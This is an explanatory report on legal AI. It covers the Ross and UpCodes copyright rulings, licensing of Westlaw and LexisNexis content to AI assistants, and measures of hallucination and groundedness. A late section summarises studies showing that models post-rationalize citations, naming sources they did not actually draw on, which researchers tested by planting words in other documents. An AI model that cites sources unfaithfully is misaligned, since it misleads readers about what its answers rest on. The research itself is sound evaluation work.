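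Thomson Reuters refused Ross a licence, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide* (2026), a law firm's account of the appeal. Ross then hired LegalEase Solutions, which wrote about 25,000 memos with help from a subcontractor, Morae Global. The drafters took many of their questions from Westlaw headnotes, which one document in the record calls "an easy way" of framing a question. Suppose a headnote read, "A landlord who accepts late rent waives the right to evict for that lateness." A drafter could easily turn it into "Does a landlord who accepts late rent waive the right to evict for that lateness?"

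The drafter then attached the graded passages from opinions, with at least one in each grade from "great" (a complete answer) to "irrelevant" (no answer). Montgomery-Reeves notes that the "great" passages were most often those Westlaw's editors had linked to the headnote. Ross therefore got the question from Westlaw and, much of the time, the best answer too.

At four to six passages each, 25,000 memos would contain 100,000 to 150,000 graded examples. Ross converted the memos into a machine-readable format and trained its program on them until it could recognise which passages answer a question well. Ross's lawyer, Mark Davies, told the judges that the wrong answers were essential because such a system learns by comparing them with the right ones.

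The finished product showed users quotations from opinions and no headnotes. Davies said it therefore could not hallucinate, or make things up. That is true of the quotations, though a later court may have overruled the case they come from.

### How the courts counted 2,243 infringed headnotes

Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross shut down early the next year. On appeal, Ross no longer disputed that its contractors had copied headnotes. It argued that nobody could own them and that, even if somebody could, its use was fair.

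The number 2,243 comes from comparing each headnote with the opinion and the memo question. An expert for Ross had identified 2,830 headnotes whose matching questions closely resembled the headnote but differed significantly from the opinion. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, reviewed these himself. For 2,243 of them, or 79 percent, he concluded that no reasonable juror could think the drafter had worked from the opinion rather than the headnote. In his 2025 ruling in the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, he held that Ross had infringed all 2,243 except any whose copyrights had expired, a question he left open.

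Many headnotes closely follow the judge's own words, so the comparison has to include the opinion. If a headnote and a memo question both repeat a sentence from the opinion, the drafter could have taken it from either source. The 2,243 headnotes are therefore the clearest cases, not all the headnotes that Ross used. Davies told the appeals court that Ross had trained on 0.08 percent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That would be about 22,400, or nearly one for each memo, whereas 2,243 is only 0.008 percent. He was probably counting every headnote used to write the memos.

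The first of the two questions on appeal was originality. Davies argued that headnotes lack even the minimal creativity that *Feist* requires. He said that West's instructions to its editors are meant to remove creativity, and that the small differences that remain should not take a judge's words away from the public. Montgomery-Reeves asked how a headnote could take the opinion away from anyone, and whether Ross could have used the same opinion to write its questions. Davies agreed that it could.

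Judge Bove tested the argument on a headnote that Ross had chosen as an example of near-verbatim copying. West's editor had taken three sentences from a paragraph, left out the citations and other material between them, and condensed the result. Bove thought this involved a judgment about what was worth telling the reader, although he added that nobody thought it remarkably creative. The panel held that the headnotes are original enough for copyright.

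The panel declined to decide whether the Key Number System, West's outline of topics, is copyrightable. The trial court had sent the panel that question too, but Ross never contested the point in its briefs. The decision therefore neither approves of developers copying the outline nor adds any new reasoning against it.

### The dispute over merger

Copyright protects the wording of an idea but not the idea. Where an idea has only a few possible wordings, owning the words would amount to owning the idea, so courts treat the two as merged and refuse protection. Ross's supporters think headnotes fit this description because legal rules are precise. An editor who changes "may" to "must" to vary the wording has stated a different rule.

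*Thomson Reuters v ROSS Innovators Amici Brief* (2025), from legal technology companies, argues that merger rules out copyright in individual headnotes. Bibas had compared a headnote writer to a sculptor who chooses what to cut away from a block of marble. Project DISCO, a technology trade group's blog, describes a brief that replies that the judge who wrote the opinion has already done the sculpting, and the editor only extracts facts from the finished work. Bibas rejected the merger defence, and the appeals court affirmed his judgment. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the panel got merger wrong and did a disservice to fair use.

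Owners argue that different editors write different headnotes for the same case. Thomson Reuters made this argument about Lexis's editors, and the existence of Lexis's competing headnotes supports it. The Copyright Alliance's brief focuses on the originality involved in selecting material. An opinion may run to thousands of words, and an editor has to decide how many points of law it contains, which sentences state them and how much background a reader needs.

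Whether merger applies depends largely on how the idea is defined. There may be few accurate ways to express one exact proposition of law, but there are a great many ways to tell lawyers what is important in an opinion. Bibas's method of counting also made merger harder to argue in this case. He included a headnote only where the question built on it differed markedly from the opinion, so each point already had at least two wordings, the judge's and the editor's. Merger would have been a better defence for headnotes that repeat the court almost word for word, but his comparison had excluded most of those. The critics still have a fair point about short statements of settled rules, for which there may be few accurate wordings beyond those two.

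Copyright does not forbid independent creation. A company that summarises an opinion without looking at West's headnote does not infringe, even if its sentence is very similar. Keeping records of how it wrote the summary would help, since a close match could otherwise look like copying.

### Why fair use failed

The copyright statute lists four factors for deciding whether an unlicensed use is fair: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, the amount taken, and the effect on the original's market or value. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reports that Bibas found the first and fourth favored Thomson Reuters and the second and third favored Ross. That was enough for Thomson Reuters to win, and the appeals court agreed with the result. Justia's *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit* (2026), a free summary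 of the court's decisions, lists the reasons as highly commercial use, minimal transformation, substantial copying, and harm to both the value of the headnotes and their potential markets. By that account, the panel's view of the amount copied was less favorable to Ross than Bibas's had been.

A use is transformative when it serves a different purpose from the original. Ross said that lawyers use headnotes to understand an opinion, while it used them to teach a computer the language of law. Bove kept asking how the finished product differed from what he saw when he logged into Westlaw in the morning. Davies eventually said that for someone trying to find a case, the two were, at some level, the same. Ross had advertised against Westlaw at prices "in line with" Westlaw's, and some law firms had switched. Stevens & Lee report Thomson Reuters' argument that Ross charged less, but the fair-use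 reasoning doesn't depend on a lower price.

On the market factor, Davies argued that nobody had sold headnotes as training material until Ross had the idea, and that an owner could defeat every fair-use defence by claiming afterwards that it would have done the same. This argument is common in AI cases, and it has force because no unlicensed user has paid for a licence. Courts usually deal with it by counting only markets that exist or that the owner is likely to enter. Here the judges had evidence of such a market, because Thomson Reuters had used headnotes to train WestSearch Plus, its own AI search function. Davies answered that WestSearch Plus used headnotes only to find other headnotes, and that Westlaw's AI rested on an algorithm from 2011.

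Ross also defined the copyrighted work differently in two of its arguments. Davies said that Ross had harmed no market because the work was the single headnote, which nobody buys on its own, but he counted the copied headnotes as a fraction of all 28 million to show that Ross had taken little. If each headnote is a separate work, Ross copied a large part of thousands of works. Ross took a tiny part only if the work is Westlaw as a whole, and the relevant market is then the one for Westlaw subscriptions, in which Ross was competing.

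Ross's admission that it could have written its questions from the opinions helped Thomson Reuters most, because it meant that Ross had copied the headnotes for convenience. But it also suggests that the copying did limited damage. If Ross had paid its contractors to work from the opinions, Thomson Reuters would have faced much the same competitor, though somewhat later and at higher cost to Ross. The warning that headnote writing would collapse applies better to a rival that republishes headnotes than to one whose customers never see them.

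Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, defends the decision and thinks it reaches well beyond legal search. The decision binds trial courts in the Third Circuit, and its emphasis on competition will help any owner whose work an AI company used to build a rival product. It will help less when the work is one of millions used to train a general chatbot that serves some other purpose. Davies reminded the panel that other trial courts had called AI training highly transformative. Legal AI is closer to Ross, because a system trained on headnotes to answer lawyers' questions would also compete with Westlaw.

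### What a legal AI developer may still do

The ruling leaves the opinions themselves free to use. A company may still collect and index ten million of them, retrieve passages and quote as much as it likes. A developer may also train a search engine on its own questions and grades, as the judges thought Ross should have done.

That route is cheaper than it was in Ross's day. LegalEase's drafters worked by hand, but a developer can now have a language model read each opinion and propose the questions, with lawyers checking a sample. If a model can also draft a passable headnote for a few cents, the public depends less on copyright to get one written, which weakens the owners' argument about cost. American copyright law requires a human author, so a publisher that leaves the writing entirely to a model may have no copyright in the result. Expert editing would still be valuable where the models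 make mistakes.

The case has not ended. In *ROSS Intelligence tells the Third Circuit it will petition for rehearing* (2026), PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases, reports that Ross asked on 7 October for an extension to 3 November to seek rehearing by the full court. Ross called the decision the first by an appeals court on whether training AI on copyrighted works is fair use. Ross has since filed the petition. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* quotes its argument that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question." Appeals courts rarely grant rehearing by the full court.

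Ross also intends to ask the Supreme Court to review the case, according to *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026), another PayAuthors report. It would normally have 90 days to file after the Third Circuit rules on the rehearing petition. Meanwhile, the panel's opinion remains precedent. Because the appeal covered only part of the case, the trial court may still have to decide whether any of the 2,243 copyrights had expired. It may also have to resolve the dispute over the headnotes outside that group and a separate claim that Ross interfered with Thomson Reuters' contracts.

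### How a private standard becomes law

A legislature that incorporates a standard by reference names it in the law without reprinting it. Federal agencies have done this under a 1966 statute. It treats a document as published in the Federal Register, the government's daily record of rules, if the Register's director approves the incorporation and the document is "reasonably available" to the people it affects. The statute does not say that the document must be free, and people often have to buy the standard. States and cities have their own procedures. Incorporation can also be indirect, as with the steel-pile standard A252 in Philadelphia.

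The law generally adopts a particular edition of a technical standard. Federal regulations expressly limit approval to the edition the agency submitted, excluding later revisions. The binding text therefore stays fixed while the standards body continues to improve its own version. If revisions took effect automatically, a private committee could change the law by publishing an update.

Nine of the ten standards at issue in *ASTM v. UpCodes* now have newer editions than the ones in the 2018 International Building Code. UpCodes still shows the older editions because it updates a standard only when a law adopts the update.

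A search engine that prefers the newest document will often return the wrong edition of an incorporated standard, though that preference works well for most subjects. The right edition depends on the place, because cities adopt new codes at different times, and sometimes on the date the builder applied for a permit. An older edition may be less safe, so an engineer could reasonably want the adopted edition to satisfy the inspector and the newest one to benefit from what the committee has learned since. An AI system that reports a requirement should therefore give the edition and the law that adopted it.

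### *ASTM v. UpCodes*

UpCodes is a for-profit startup with a searchable database of building codes and the standards they incorporate. Anyone with an account can read them for free, and subscribers can also bookmark and annotate documents and use AI tools. UpCodes began posting ASTM's standards in 2024, and ASTM sued for copyright and trademark infringement. ASTM also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to take the standards down while the case proceeded. The trial judge refused, and the Third Circuit affirmed on 7 April 2026.

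According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the court found under the first fair-use factor that UpCodes had a transformative purpose, even though it had not changed a word. ASTM writes standards to promote good industrial practice, while UpCodes publishes them to show people what the law requires. UpCodes also had a strong reason to copy, because nobody can distribute the text of a law without reproducing it. The court gave little weight to the subscriptions because any account holder can read the standards for free, and it reasoned that customers pay for the tools.

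The second factor strongly favoured UpCodes because technical standards are factual, and incorporation into law moves them still further from the kind of work that copyright mainly protects. On the third factor, the judges accepted that UpCodes had to copy whole standards because the building code incorporates them whole. ASTM objected in particular to the copying of "non-mandatory" portions, such as explanatory notes, but the court thought these could still have legal effect and might be needed to understand the mandatory portions.

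Only the market factor was uncertain. The court accepted that UpCodes' copies were effective substitutes for ASTM's, but it could not tell whether free copies of old editions reduced sales of new ones, or what share of ASTM's revenue came from incorporated standards. It saw a clear public benefit in access to the law, but also a possible public harm if ASTM lost so much money that it stopped updating its standards. The ruling therefore left the funding argument open, although ASTM did not yet have the figures to support it.

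A preliminary injunction depends on who is likely to win, and the appeals court decided only whether the trial judge had abused his discretion in refusing one. Further evidence could still change the outcome. For instance, ASTM could compare sales of the nine superseded editions before and after UpCodes posted them, and do the same for the current editions. A sharp fall in sales of the current editions would be much stronger evidence for the owners than a fall in sales of the superseded ones. Reed Smith's *When standards become law, fair use kicks in*, a law firm's analysis, stresses the gaps in the record and cautions that the decision "is not a green light for AI training."

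Ross and UpCodes were both businesses that offered the public a substitute for the owner's product, so neither profit nor competition can explain the different outcomes. UpCodes copied the law itself, and it had no other way to show people that text. Ross already had the law, in ten million opinions, and copied Thomson Reuters's headnotes describing it. Cendali drew this distinction for Thomson Reuters, pointing out that UpCodes had copied only standards incorporated into law that were otherwise unavailable.

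### The earlier case against Public.Resource.Org

In 2013, ASTM, the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) and a society of heating and cooling engineers sued Public.Resource.Org, which had posted hundreds of their standards. The D.C. Circuit's 2023 ruling in the case, which Restrepo found persuasive, held that noncommercial posting of standards incorporated into law was fair use, for reasons close to those in *UpCodes*.

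Two differences between the cases matter for anyone who builds an AI service. Public.Resource.Org is a nonprofit with nothing to sell, so the D.C. Circuit did not have to consider a company with paying subscribers. *UpCodes* goes further by covering such a company, though only provisionally. The earlier case also had better evidence about harm, because it had a full record. Public.Resource.Org had been posting standards for about fifteen years, and the owners could not produce an economic analysis showing that this had hurt them. ASTM's sales had risen over the period. That is the best available evidence against the prediction that free posting will ruin standards bodies, but an obscure archive of scanned documents may take fewer customers from ASTM than a polished website designed for builders would.

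In 2022, the trial court examined 217 standards and found fair use for 184 in full and one in part. It ruled against Public.Resource.Org on the other 32 because the posted text differed in substance from what the law had incorporated. A publisher that posts the wrong year's edition therefore misinforms its readers and loses its fair use defense.

Neither appeals court held that a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law. The Fifth Circuit had come closer in 2002, in *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress*. Peter Veeck had posted the building codes of two small Texas towns, which had adopted a private organisation's model code. The full court held that he could copy the code as the towns' law, but it distinguished laws that merely refer to an outside standard. Under fair use, each defendant has to justify its own copying, so someone who wants to put an incorporated standard into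 a retrieval system has good precedents for text that is actually law, but no general permission.

### The Pro Codes Act

The Pro Codes Act, which was before Congress again in 2026, would settle the ownership question for standards bodies. Under the version the House voted on in July 2024, a standard incorporated into law keeps its copyright if its owner puts the incorporated text online for free within a reasonable time, with a searchable table of contents and index or something equivalent. A majority voted for that version, but the fast-track procedure required two-thirds. The current bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

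NFPA, which publishes the National Electrical Code, supports the bill. It already lets people read its codes free online and earns money from selling copies, so the bill would require little change and would protect those sales. ASME, an engineering society that publishes codes for boilers and pressure vessels, opposes it. The bill's free-viewing condition costs most to an organisation whose customers pay mainly to read the text, because some would stop paying if they could read it free online. Standards bodies with different sources of income can therefore draw different conclusions from the same argument about funding.

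Libraries, by contrast, object that the only guaranteed public copy could be a read-only page under the owner's control and terms of service. The 2024 text allowed an owner to require viewers to create an account and agree to its terms, as long as viewing was free and the owner did not use personal information without consent.

This kind of free viewing would not necessarily permit machine retrieval. The 2024 text required owners to display a standard for people to review, but not to offer a download, a data feed or permission to index. The owner's terms could prohibit the automated fetching that a retrieval system depends on, and copyright would still cover the stored copy and the displayed passages. An AI agent that opened the page once to answer one person's question would copy less but could still breach the terms.

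The developer could argue fair use, which the 2024 text did not expressly abolish, but the argument would probably be harder to win. UpCodes succeeded partly because its readers needed access to the law. If Congress had required a free official copy, an owner could say that readers no longer needed another one. The D.C. Circuit case suggests that this argument would not be decisive, because the standards bodies there already offered free reading rooms and still lost. But a court might give more weight to a system of access that Congress designed than to one that the owners set up.

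The bill would still help people who want to check an answer. Today an AI system that names A252 as the governing standard may send the reader to a page that sells it, quite possibly in the wrong edition. If the owner had to post the incorporated text, the system could link to it and the reader could look up the wall thickness, even if the system had no permission to read the page.

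## The case for connecting AI to licensed legal databases

Thomson Reuters refused Ross a licence, but since May 2026 its subscribers have been able to query its legal research service from inside Claude, Anthropic's general AI assistant. Thomson Reuters and its rival LexisNexis argue that AI should answer legal questions from a collection that professionals maintain and customers pay to use, instead of from the open web or its training.

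In a blog post described by LawSites, Joel Hron, Thomson Reuters' chief technology officer, accepts that lawyers will use general assistants for early exploration. He thinks lawyers should finish the work in a professional system, because it ends only "when someone can put their name on it". LawSites notes that this conveniently makes Thomson Reuters' products indispensable, but agrees that invented citations are a real concern. Sean Fitzpatrick, the LexisNexis chief executive, would keep the whole job in "one trusted environment", according to a company announcement.

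Both companies have a lot of money at stake. The Star's *Anthropic expands Claude's AI tools for law firms, lawyers* (2026) reports that investors sold off shares in data and professional-services companies after Anthropic released workplace plug-ins in January. In Computing's *‘Frankly we’re a bit lucky’*, Roth, a Thomson Reuters executive, replied that her company's AI rests on "assets that competitors simply don't have". Those assets keep their value only if outside AI systems cannot copy them, which helps explain how the companies designed their products.

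### The publisher's own assistant

Thomson Reuters sells an AI assistant, CoCounsel Legal. LexisNexis sells Lexis+ with Protégé, which replaced Lexis+ AI in February 2026, according to LawSites' *LexisNexis Launches Lexis+ with Protégé* (2026). In both products, the publisher runs the search, chooses which models are available and designs the interface. Subscribers can follow a citation to the full decision and its citator flag.

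The publishers rely on AI companies for much of the technology in their AI products. Thomson Reuters (2026) announced that it had rebuilt CoCounsel using Anthropic's toolkit for building AI agents, and LexisNexis (2026) added Anthropic's legal plug-ins to Protégé.

Even a publisher's assistant sometimes goes beyond vetted content. LexisNexis offers a Legal AI mode for authoritative legal work and a General AI mode that also draws on the open web. In its *General Terms and Conditions* (2026), LexisNexis disclaims responsibility for the accuracy of web content. A lawyer therefore needs to know both the company and the mode that produced an answer.

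### The LexisNexis partnership with Harvey

LexisNexis (2025) announced a partnership in June 2025 with Harvey, a startup that sells an AI assistant to law firms. Two months later, Harvey opened a trial version of a feature called Ask LexisNexis. When a lawyer types a question in Harvey, Harvey passes it to LexisNexis and displays the answer that comes back. The models that write the answer run inside LexisNexis's infrastructure, according to Canadian Lawyer's *LexisNexis teams up with Harvey in legal data alliance*.

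Harvey's *Introducing Ask LexisNexis®* (2025) says answers carry pinpoint citations, links to the full text and a status from Shepard's, the LexisNexis citator. The answers draw on federal and state cases, statutes, administrative codes and agency decisions, a list that doesn't include treatises. LexisNexis's editorial data still influences the answers, because its models use maps of how cases and points of law relate.

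At least through this feature, Harvey has therefore bought answers rather than a copy of the case law that it could index itself. LexisNexis (2025) describes its role as an "AI engine" for other companies' legal tools. The arrangement protects the collection from copying, but Harvey cannot improve the search or check what it missed.

Accounts differ on who may use the feature. Harvey opened the trial to all its users, while *LexisNexis Partners with Harvey in Strategic AI Alliance*, a trade-news item, describes access for Harvey users who also subscribe to LexisNexis. The trial may have been open to more users than the regular product. The companies' contract does not appear to be public. LawNext, a legal technology podcast, notes that RELX, the parent of LexisNexis, had invested in Harvey shortly before the deal, so another startup could not count on getting the same terms.

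### The Thomson Reuters connector for Claude

A connector lets an assistant use an outside service while it answers. Most connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic developed. The service publishes a list of tools, each with a short description. When a tool seems relevant to a user's question, the assistant sends it a request, gets text back and reads that text along with the rest of the conversation. A database owner can offer a tool that returns whole documents or one that returns much less. The free connector for CourtListener, released on the same day as Thomson Reuters', gives Claude access to court decisions themselves.

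Thomson Reuters chose to have its connector return finished research. *MCP Connector* describes the first version, which had four tools for starting a research project, checking its progress, fetching the report and asking a follow-up question. The expanded version of August 2026 sends every legal request through a single tool, Ask CoCounsel. Thomson Reuters says in its guide to that version that this keeps the legal reasoning in CoCounsel, where the outside assistant cannot second-guess it.

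Suppose a lawyer asks Claude how California courts have treated non-compete agreements for executives since 2020. Claude passes the question to CoCounsel, which searches Westlaw for several minutes and returns a memo with citations and links, but not the opinions themselves. If the memo misstates a holding, Claude can't check it against the opinion, so the lawyer has to follow the link. The Star reported that customers would have Westlaw's primary-law database within Claude, which suggests more access than the connector provided. The guide to the first version directed users to Westlaw itself for a specific document or an exhaustive list of results.

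LexisNexis has been more wary of connectors. Its chief technology officer, Dickason (2026), describes in *What We Learned from Evaluating MCP-Based Workflows for Authoritative Legal AI* how the company compares a language model alone, the same kind of model with a LexisNexis connector, and Protégé. The connector fails if the model adds citations or interpretations that LexisNexis did not supply, or if a reader could think the whole answer came from LexisNexis. It must also answer consistently when someone repeats a question.

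The worry about blended answers is reasonable. When Robert Ambrogi of LawSites used the CourtListener connector to ask about the Ross case, Claude's overview drew partly on CourtListener and partly on other websites. Thomson Reuters' single tool does not remove the problem, because Claude can still paraphrase the memo or add to it. But Protégé's General AI mode also combines LexisNexis content with the web, so blending alone is no reason to prefer the publisher's product, though LexisNexis at least controls how that product labels its sources.

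### What the licences allow

Thomson Reuters offers the Claude connector only to CoCounsel Legal subscribers, as a pilot that it may withdraw without notice, according to its support page, *CoCounsel Legal MCP connector*. The page also bars customers from using Thomson Reuters content with another "Professional AI Tool", but does not define the term. It presumably covers rival legal assistants but not Claude.

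Products that combine a general model with legal features are harder to classify. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) presents a version of its GPT-6 Astra model configured for legal work, which Harvey can also build on. Ambrogi's *Yesterday Came OpenAI’s Launch Into Legal* (2026) lists Thomson Reuters among the vendors with new ChatGPT plug-ins. A law firm would need to ask Thomson Reuters which combinations it permits.

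The standard terms cover what subscribers may do with documents outside these products. Thomson Reuters (2023) published the American version used here but lists an update dated 1 September 2026, so details may have changed.

| What a subscriber wants to do | LexisNexis, June 2026 | Thomson Reuters, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Paste a document into an outside AI tool | Allowed for incidental use if the tool retains nothing and its terms rule out training | No rule specific to pasting; general limits on copying and sharing apply |
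| Let software search the database | Only with written permission, which outside AI agents also need | Only with written permission |
| Train an AI model on the content | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Give a document to a non-subscriber | Allowed infrequently, except for restricted personal data | Limited extracts, infrequently and with credit |

LexisNexis also forbids "systematic" pasting, even by hand. A lawyer may paste one opinion into a suitable tool for a summary, but a firm whose staff do this with every case they find is probably in breach, because LexisNexis would then serve mainly as a data source for another product. The subscriber must check the tool's data policy before each use and is liable if the tool does not qualify.

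### What the subscription pays for

Legal texts need constant maintenance. A legislature may pass an act that replaces "ten days" in a statute with "fifteen days", and someone then has to merge that change into the code and record when it takes effect. LexisNexis says it adds four million documents a day to its collection. A model's training data cannot keep up with these changes, but an assistant connected to a legal database can search the current version.

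The subscription also pays for headnotes and key numbers, which help with searching. Thomson Reuters says more than 2,600 experts shape how CoCounsel reasons. After the Ross ruling, a company that wants to train a competing search engine on Westlaw's headnotes has little choice but to ask for a licence.

The publishers' best argument is that their databases track how later cases have treated an opinion, since the opinion's own text cannot show whether it is still good law. Thomson Reuters reports 1.4 billion validity signals from its citator, KeyCite, and Harvey's users get information from Shepard's, LexisNexis's citator, with their answers. A developer could compile a similar record from public opinions, but it would need nearly all of them and a reliable way to determine how each one treats earlier cases.

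A licence also gives the supplier legal obligations to the customer. LexisNexis promises to defend subscribers against claims that its service infringes copyright, which is useful while courts are still deciding what AI companies may copy. The promise does not cover claims that arise because the subscriber combined the material with a product LexisNexis had not approved in writing.

### How far the supplier answers for mistakes

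Thomson Reuters calls its AI "fiduciary-grade", but its 2023 terms do not create a fiduciary's legal duty, such as a trustee or lawyer has, to put another person's interests first. In those terms, the company states that it is not giving legal advice, does not promise freedom from errors or omissions, and holds customers solely responsible for decisions they base on the service. It also caps most damages at twelve months' charges. LexisNexis supplies its service "as is" and caps damages at the customer's direct loss or a year's payments, whichever is less.

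Suppose a small firm pays $10,000 a year and loses a $500,000 claim because its assistant missed that a case had been overruled. The firm could recover at most $10,000 under either cap, and it would first have to overcome the publisher's disclaimers.

The publishers can fairly reply that software companies commonly limit their liability and that lawyers have a professional duty to check the work anyway. Thomson Reuters' *AI Usage Policy* (2026) requires a qualified professional to review AI output before anyone uses it to give legal advice, which fits Hron's view that somebody must sign the work. But under this arrangement the lawyer is responsible for any mistakes, while the publisher mostly risks its reputation and future sales.

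The policy also excludes some people who might benefit, because it requires professional review before AI output becomes a substantial factor in a decision with legal effects. A tenant who has no lawyer and relies on CoCounsel to decide how to answer an eviction notice would apparently break that rule, even if they could afford the subscription.

### Readers who cannot open the citation

CoCounsel's links lead to Westlaw and Practical Law, Thomson Reuters' collection of practice guides. A lawyer who orders a memo can follow them to check each source. A client who receives the memo, or an opponent without a lawyer, will reach a sign-in page and can't use the link to check that the source exists or what it says.

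How easily a reader without a subscription can check a lawyer's memo depends on the source it cites. If the memo cites a decision in the Federal Reporter, the reader can probably find the opinion free by its name or reporter citation. If it gives only a Westlaw number, a free copy is harder to find. A Practical Law guide or a KeyCite flag has no public copy, so the reader has to trust the lawyer's account of it.

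Both publishers design these products for subscribing professionals and allow only infrequent sharing, such as a lawyer sending a client the decisions behind a piece of advice. A legal aid website that answers thousands of people a month could not rely on that permission. Thomson Reuters also warns connector users not to redistribute responses outside their Claude session in ways that would breach their licence. Docket numbers and links to free copies would help readers check the decisions without giving away the publishers' editorial work.

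### Measuring coverage and publishing tests

Thomson Reuters says CoCounsel works across 1.9 billion documents, while LexisNexis claims a repository of 200 billion. LexisNexis is very unlikely to have a hundred times as much American law, so the companies must be counting different things. Neither total shows how complete the collection is, because measuring that would require a list of everything it should contain.

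A subscriber could estimate a database's coverage of court decisions by drawing 1,000 decisions at random from court records and looking up each one by hand. If the database contained 900 of them, its coverage would be about 90 percent, give or take two percentage points. The bans on automated searching would make a much larger study difficult without permission.

Even that test would evaluate only the database, and the assistant may search only part of it. When an assistant misses a case, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the database lacked it or the search failed to find it. Thomson Reuters says that its "citation ledger" makes every source traceable in one click. A lawyer can use the ledger to check the sources behind an answer, but not to identify relevant cases that CoCounsel missed.

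The contracts may also discourage people from publishing what they find. Thomson Reuters' 2023 terms treat "performance information" derived from a customer's use of the service as the company's property, which customers may not publish without permission. Read literally, that could cover a table of CoCounsel's error rates. But the terms preserve legal rights that a contract cannot remove, so a court might not enforce the ban that broadly. Thomson Reuters' *General Terms and Conditions* (2025), a version for France, still uses the same definition.

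LexisNexis's 2026 terms have no clause against publishing test results, and their confidentiality rules mainly protect contracts, prices and unreleased products. But the terms make outside professional service providers ineligible to use a customer's login. A law firm that hired an independent evaluator would have to arrange access with LexisNexis or have its own staff enter the questions.

LexisNexis's Canadian business, in *Why General-Purpose AI Tools Fall Short in Legal Practice* (2025), encourages open comparisons as long as they are "methodologically sound". This condition is fair because a few demonstration questions prove little about either kind of tool. But Dickason reports the company's own comparison without scores or test questions, so nobody outside LexisNexis can judge whether it meets the same standard. The publishers could keep their collections closed and still answer much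 of this criticism by letting independent researchers run large tests and publish the results.

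## The case for limiting each claim to what the system has read

A system without a Westlaw or Lexis licence can answer legal questions honestly if it claims no more than its documents support. If it has read the court's free PDF of *UpCodes*, it can quote page 14 and describe the ruling. It cannot tell from the PDF whether the ruling is still good law, so it should say that it has not checked this and tell the reader where to check.

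On this view, poor access makes an answer shorter or more tentative, but not false. The same limit applies to licensed systems. When Claude receives a finished memo from CoCounsel, it has read the memo but not the cases it cites. The approach has two problems. Most useful statements about the law go beyond any single document, and readers may take a careful sentence to mean more than it states.

### Correctness and groundedness

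*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford-led study of AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, graded answers on two scales. On the correctness scale, an answer is correct if it is factually right and relevant, even if it is incomplete, and incorrect if it contains any false information. It is a refusal if the system declines to answer or gives something irrelevant.

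The study also grades correct answers for groundedness. A grounded answer backs its key statements with valid references to relevant legal documents, and an ungrounded answer gives no references for them. A misgrounded answer cites a source that does not support the statement or does not apply. The study gives the example of an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The answer is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015) and misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966), which concerns the warnings police must give suspects.

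Magesh and colleagues count every incorrect answer as a hallucination. They also count the *Miranda* answer, because it falsely asserts that the case supports the claim. They class refusals and ungrounded answers as incomplete. A true statement with no source therefore ranks above the same statement with the wrong source. This seems right because the uncited statement, though it gives readers nothing to check, does not send them to the wrong case.

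Computer scientists use "grounded" more loosely, for an answer that keeps to the documents the system retrieved, even if they were the wrong ones. If a collection includes the 2017 trial-court ruling against Public.Resource.Org but lacks the 2018 reversal, an answer drawn from that ruling would be grounded in this sense and still misstate the law. A developer could truthfully report a high groundedness score for a system that gives people overruled law.

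Vendors have sometimes defined hallucination just as narrowly. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and its assistant did link to a real case when the researchers asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. A different judge had written the opinion. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) describes a general shift from legal AI without retrieval, which invented citations outright, to systems with retrieval, which tend to cite real documents that are out of date or incomplete for the purpose.

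### Whether the model used the source it cites

A source can support an answer that the model did not take from it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document helped cause the model to make it. In the paper's example, a model asked about the capital of Germany may write "Berlin" from memory and then look for a document to cite. If it picks one that names Berlin as the capital, the citation is correct but unfaithful. It may also pick a document about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin". The paper calls both cases post-rationalization.

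Researchers took a few words from a model's cited answer, added them to another document, and asked the question again. The model, Command R+, then cited the altered document 57 percent of the time if it had previously identified that document as relevant but not cited it, and 12 percent of the time if the document was chosen at random.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control run without the planted words. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, citing an article about Ledger. When the researchers pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode instead. Planted words moved the citation for 14, 15 and 9 percent of claims on three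 sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 3 percent on a set based on web pages. Other developers had trained three search agents from the same model by rewarding correct answers, and these agents did no better.

Neither study used legal documents or a current leading model, so the percentages are weak evidence about legal products. But the conditions for this error are common in law, because opinions quote one another. Dozens of decisions may repeat a sentence from a leading case, and a model that matches words could cite any of them, including one that quotes the sentence to reject it.

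*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested search agents by removing every document that supported the right answer. Every model then did worse with search than without it. The agents could often answer from their training and used search largely to confirm those answers. Irrelevant results led them away from correct ones.

A lawyer who opens the cited page needs to know whether it supports the claim. If page 14 contains the quoted words, the quotation is sound however the model arrived at it. Whether the model used the source matters when the system says where its answer came from. If the model attached the citation after writing the answer, "the opinion supports this" can still be true, but "this answer comes from the opinion" would be false. A system's log shows which documents it opened but not which ones influenced the wording, so it is safer to claim only that the opinion supports the answer.

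### A ladder of claims

The table ranks claims about the *UpCodes* decision roughly by how much a system must have read to make them, and gives a wording that each amount of reading would justify.

| Claim | What the system must have read | A wording this justifies |
|---|---|---|
| The citation exists | A court or database record that matches the name, court and number | "The Third Circuit decided this case on 7 April 2026." |
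| The decision contains these words | The passage, in an identified copy, and enough around it to know who wrote it | "Page 14 of the court's PDF says that UpCodes publishes 'only what the law is'." |
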